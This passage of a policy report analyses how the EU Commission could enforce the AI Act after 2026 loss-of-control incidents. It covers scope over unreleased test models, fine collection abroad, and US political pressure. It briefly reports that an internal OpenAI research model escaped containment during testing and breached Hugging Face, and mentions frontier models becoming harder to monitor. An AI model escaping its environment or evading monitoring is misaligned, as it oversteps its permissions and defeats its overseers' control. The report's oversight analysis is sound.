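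On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that one subject of the requests was whether these models run in environments they cannot break out of. Days later, in an interview covered by Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name.

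The press has described what followed in stronger terms than the Commission has. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had already voluntarily submitted documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

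On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. Virkkunen's statements show only that each company had received a formal request by 12 October, and that request may have been one of the August letters.

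As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no proceedings against a GPAI provider, no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine. This is not especially slow compared with its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under that law, against X, within months of the duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

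### Models that are still in testing

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that is being tested outside the EU and has not been placed on the EU market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The problem for the Commission is that the model was not on the market, rather than where it was tested, since a provider's location is irrelevant under Article 2(1)(a).

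Several provisions favour the companies. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity before a model reaches the market. An internal model that OpenAI built to study AI capabilities and never sold could fall under both exclusions.

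The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's text offers some support for this reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and Article 52 can require them to notify the Commission before training is complete. These rules would achieve little if providers could ignore them until a model's release.

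The two sets of provisions are compatible if the duties apply to the development of any model that the company eventually releases in the EU. Once it released the model, the company would have to show that it had managed the risks since pre-training. On that reading, the Commission could examine an escape that happened during the testing of a model now on the market, but it would have no power over a model that was never released.

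To go further, the Commission could rely on its guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI's internal model came from the same run as a model it sells in the EU, the Commission could argue that the internal model was already on the market and that Article 2(8) no longer applied. This is probably its best argument, but it depends on technical facts that perhaps only OpenAI knows, and the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

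Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains within the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A test in which an agent escapes by accident and breaks into a real company does not fit that definition well, even though the agent has reached the real world.

The Commission could also examine the company instead of the unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU and must protect them and manage their risks. A failure to contain one model may be evidence that the company's procedures for its other models are inadequate. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The requests for information fit this approach, since the Commission can ask any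 provider about its compliance without first deciding whether the Act covers the model that escaped. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to prove that the company breached a duty that applied to it.

Experts disagree about how far the powers extend. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. He sees the Act as product legislation built around placing on the market, which makes it hard to apply to a model that has never been a product. He compares the incidents to a situation covered by EU product liability law, which lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI model, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

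Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. But when he lists those powers, he speaks of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which does not answer Gori's point about models that have not been placed there.

Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts it would prevent another incident, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. He also wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's access to the internet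 until the company has solved the problem. Such a safeguard would help more than a sales ban where the model was never on sale. But under Article 93, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model or persuade the company to offer the safeguard as a commitment.

### Staff and the demands of critics

Before enforcement began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). At the end of July, the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people to read replies from more than 30 companies, test models and prepare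 cases that may go to court. Christoph reports that the research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030.

The 2026 amendments, often called the AI Omnibus, left the AI Office's powers over GPAI models unchanged but extended its supervision to AI systems built on their provider's own model and to those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore has the same regulator for both. The office must also handle complaints about chatbots while it investigates escapes of AI models from laboratories.

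Critics mostly want the Commission to use its existing powers and rely less on companies' reports about themselves. Uuk describes a November letter in which Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify a provider's claims about computing power and test results. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident, so the company that lost control of a model may also be the only one to examine why.

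Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access alone would not be enough, because companies still decide largely for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them. Companies could adopt it fairly cheaply. Placing inspectors in a Californian laboratory, however, would require the company's consent or a new law, and an EU law would be hard to enforce there without American cooperation.

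## Whether a fine on a foreign firm can be collected

The Commission may also need American cooperation to collect a fine. It can lawfully fine a Californian company that supplies a model in the EU, even if the company owns nothing there. If the company refuses to pay, national authorities can seize what it owns inside the EU, but elsewhere the Commission needs the help of a foreign court. The Commission has not yet fined a GPAI provider, so no court has ruled on such a fine. The best evidence on whether one could be collected comes from fines under other EU laws.

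### Collecting inside the EU

Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) makes the Commission's fines enforceable without a new trial. The Commission takes its decision to an authority in the member state where the company has assets. That authority checks only that the decision is authentic, then attaches an enforcement order. Bailiffs can then seize property or freeze a bank account under national civil procedure, much as they would for an unpaid court judgment. National courts hear complaints about how the bailiffs behave, but only the EU's own courts can suspend enforcement.

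Under Article 108 of the EU's *Financial Regulation*, a company that appeals a fine must either pay it provisionally or lodge a financial guarantee. If a bank in Frankfurt gives the guarantee and the company loses, the Commission can collect from the bank, wherever the company keeps its own money. Intel paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009 while it appealed, and got the money back after the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022.

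National data protection fines are much slower to collect. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable. The Commission imposes fines under Article 101 of the AI Act, and they need no such confirmation, so the Irish record is a poor guide to how quickly they can be collected.

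If the Commission fines only a Californian parent company, bailiffs can seize the parent's shares in its Irish subsidiary and any money that European customers owe the parent directly. They normally can't seize money in the subsidiary's bank account, because the subsidiary is a separate company. The Commission would therefore want to fine both companies and make each liable for the full amount.

EU competition law often allows this. The Court of Justice presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. In *Sumal* (2021), it held that a cartel victim can sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the two form one economic unit and their businesses are linked. *Sumal* concerned damages under competition law, so the Commission would have to persuade the Court to extend the reasoning to AI Act fines.

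### Collecting abroad

Article 299 has no force outside the EU. The Commission's debt-recovery rules, which EUmonitor reproduces, also let it seek an enforcement order from a competent court, but an American court would almost certainly refuse to issue one. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than compensating a private person.

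State law leads to the same result. California, Delaware and most other states have adopted the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, which excludes any judgment that is "a fine or other penalty". The Act also covers only court judgments, and the Commission is not a court. If the General Court upheld a fine, the Commission would have a court judgment, but it would still be for a fine.

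American judges have some room to interpret the exclusion. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a French award for breaching a copyright order was not a penalty, because it was meant to protect a private owner's rights. That reasoning would not help the Commission, since an AI Act fine punishes a breach of public rules and the money goes into the EU budget. European courts are similarly reluctant to collect fines for American regulators.

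The Commission would find it no easier to collect a fine in China. Under China's Civil Procedure Law, courts can recognise foreign court judgments on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity, but must refuse any that would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A Commission decision is not a court judgment, and a Chinese judge could easily decide that a European fine on a leading Chinese AI company harms China's sovereignty. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments doesn't help the Commission in either country, because it excludes administrative matters.

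### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company that sells a facial search engine to police forces, has avoided paying GDPR fines for years. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting people's photographs in breach of the GDPR, and France later added €5.2 million for not complying. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and threatened further penalties if it did not comply with four orders. The regulator also found that Clearview broke the law by not appointing an EU representative, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

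Clearview did not contest most of these decisions and has not paid, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the unpaid fines outside the United Kingdom at more than $100 million, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so there is little to seize there. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* (Lupa.cz) treats the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and finds that the test is going badly.

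Clearview appealed only in Britain, against a fine of £7.5 million. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The deletion order may worry the company more than the fine.

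Some of those pursuing Clearview have turned to its managers. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some GDPR violations are crimes. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes this as a test of whether prosecutors can succeed where fines have not. PPC Land reported that the head of the Dutch regulator, Aleid Wolfsen, had said his office would investigate whether it could fine the managers personally. Chapter V of the AI Act contains no criminal offences, and Article 101 does not mention managers.

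The GDPR can apply to Clearview because it collects Europeans' photographs, whether or not it has any European customers. Its case is a better guide to AI developers that give their weights away and earn nothing in Europe than to companies that sell API access in the EU and have revenue to lose there.

### X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's wider group of companies.

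According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the Commission addressed its decision to X's Irish company, two American parent companies and Musk personally. It treated all four as one provider, relying on competition cases about parent companies that fully own their subsidiaries. Musk and his companies appealed on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*, so they had to pay the fine provisionally or provide a guarantee. It is unclear which they chose.

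One appeal comes from X.AI Holdings, a Nevada company that was also the parent of the AI developer xAI. It argues that the DSA does not let the Commission treat related companies as one provider or borrow the idea of a "single economic entity" from competition law, according to EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026). The AI Act also places its duties and fines on a "provider", so a win for X.AI Holdings would make it harder to fine OpenAI's American parent for a breach by its Irish company, or to fine the Irish company for a breach by the parent. If X.AI Holdings loses, the ruling would help the Commission, though the AI Act has its own definition of a provider.

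X has changed its conduct while contesting the fine. On 15 July 2026 the EU accepted measures that X had proposed to remedy the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). When the Commission imposed the fine, it gave X 90 days to comply or face further penalties, according to EDRi's *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X*. The DSA allows daily penalties for continued non-compliance, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not, so the Commission would have to impose a new fine on a GPAI provider that ignored the first.

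### Chinese companies

Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, appealed, and the fine is not payable until a court confirms it. TikTok has Irish companies and a large European advertising business, so the delay comes from Irish procedure, not a lack of assets.

DeepSeek had no such presence when Italy's data protection authority questioned it in January 2025. Its companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data but did not fine them. DeepSeek appointed a GDPR representative some months later. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. DeepSeek had therefore started to negotiate, although nobody had collected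 any money from it.

The Commission's case against Temu, a Chinese-founded shopping platform, depends on the company's presence in Ireland. In July 2026 the Commission formally accused Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, and its EU operating company of obstructing an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026). It had not imposed a fine at that stage. The Commission carried out the inspection under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies, and it has no equivalent power over GPAI providers.

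### Losing the market instead of paying

Since the Commission can't collect a fine in California, its main leverage over a company there is access to European customers. That leverage depends on what the company earns in Europe, while the maximum fine grows with its worldwide turnover. Suppose the company has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, so the maximum fine is €60 million. If it made a profit of €80 million a year in the EU, it would pay the fine to keep that business. If its EU profit were only €2 million a year, the fine would equal 30 years of that profit, and the company would do better to leave.

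Leaving the EU market would not cancel the fine. Customers in Milan and Warsaw may still owe the developer for past use, and a court could order them to pay the Commission instead. If a cloud company resells the model, the cloud company's European subsidiary may owe the developer a share of the fees. But the contract may be between two American companies, in which case a European bailiff could not seize that debt. A developer with an Irish subsidiary has more assets that could be seized, including the subsidiary itself.

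Those who believe that market access makes EU rules effective can point to companies that comply without being forced to. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies following EU rules because the market is too valuable to give up. Christoph describes platforms that took the DSA more seriously once the Commission began sending requests and preliminary findings, before it had fined anyone. Fabbri suggests that large platforms worry less about the DSA's fairly small fines than about revealing how their services work.

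The Clearview case supports those who doubt that a fine on a foreign firm can be collected. CADE Project sees a major gap in the EU's ability to enforce its privacy rulings against companies with no physical presence there. Noyb blames the regulators for not finding a way to enforce their fines and bans.

The two sides are mostly describing different companies. Bradford's argument fits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers. It is much weaker for a laboratory in Hangzhou that posts weights on a public repository and sells nothing in Europe. A fine of up to €15 million might have no practical effect on that laboratory unless it later wanted to open an office or sell a hosted service in the EU.

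### Models that others already host

Market restrictions also work less well against the Hangzhou laboratory. If the Commission asks the laboratory to withdraw its model, it can delete the files from its own page, but anyone who has downloaded them can upload them again, and developers also publish modified versions under new names. Regulators are concerned that open-source software may rely heavily on Chinese AI without its users realising it (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*).

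The AI Act gives the Commission no direct power over the hosts, but the DSA may offer a way to reach them. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with the sale of products that break EU law. National courts and authorities can order a host to remove such content if national or EU law gives them that power. A host that knows about the content and leaves it up can also lose its protection from liability. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner used the DSA to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies had to assess the report, but it did not oblige them to remove the app.

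Applying this to model weights would be harder. An authority would have to show that a file is illegal because, for example, its developer failed to publish a training summary or ignored a withdrawal request. A host could reply that the duty belongs to the developer and that the file itself is legal. The authority would have a better case if the Commission had found that the model posed a serious systemic risk. Even then, an order against Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, would not remove copies from a Chinese repository or a file-sharing network.

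A regulator can also put pressure on the companies that use the model. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator banned the use of Clearview's service in the Netherlands and warned companies working with it of "hefty fines". The regulator could do this because a Dutch customer searching Clearview's database would itself be breaking data protection law.

Chapter V doesn't give the Commission the same power over downstream providers. A company in Utrecht that builds a customer service tool on a withdrawn model will usually have no GPAI duties. National authorities can act against the tool if it breaks the Act's separate rules for AI systems. EU market surveillance law also lets them order the removal of online content, or have access to it blocked, if a product poses a serious risk and no other measure works. The AI Act applies that law to AI systems, so they could use it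 against a chatbot but probably not against model weights alone.

A withdrawal could still make banks and public bodies reluctant to use the model, and it would end official downloads and any service the developer runs for EU customers. It would do little to stop someone who already has the weights from misusing them.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government objects to the fines themselves. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that target American companies. Shortly after the fine on X, the US trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the DSA, and four campaigners from entering the country.

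In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case in the General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The objection is weak for X as a whole, which has an Irish company and millions of European users, but more plausible for its American parent companies. A developer that runs its models from California and has no European office could easily raise the same objection.

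The Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the case would not affect wider relations with Washington, including talks on tariffs. The Commission has kept the fine on X in place and is defending it in court.

American pressure is more likely to affect the Commission's decisions before collection, such as whether to open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic and how large a fine to impose. It doesn't stop a bailiff in Dublin from enforcing a fine. Member states would bear the cost of any new tariffs, so some may prefer a settlement. The pressure may have eased since November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk reports that the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and that Commission President Ursula von der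 Leyen sees working with Congress as an opening for talks.
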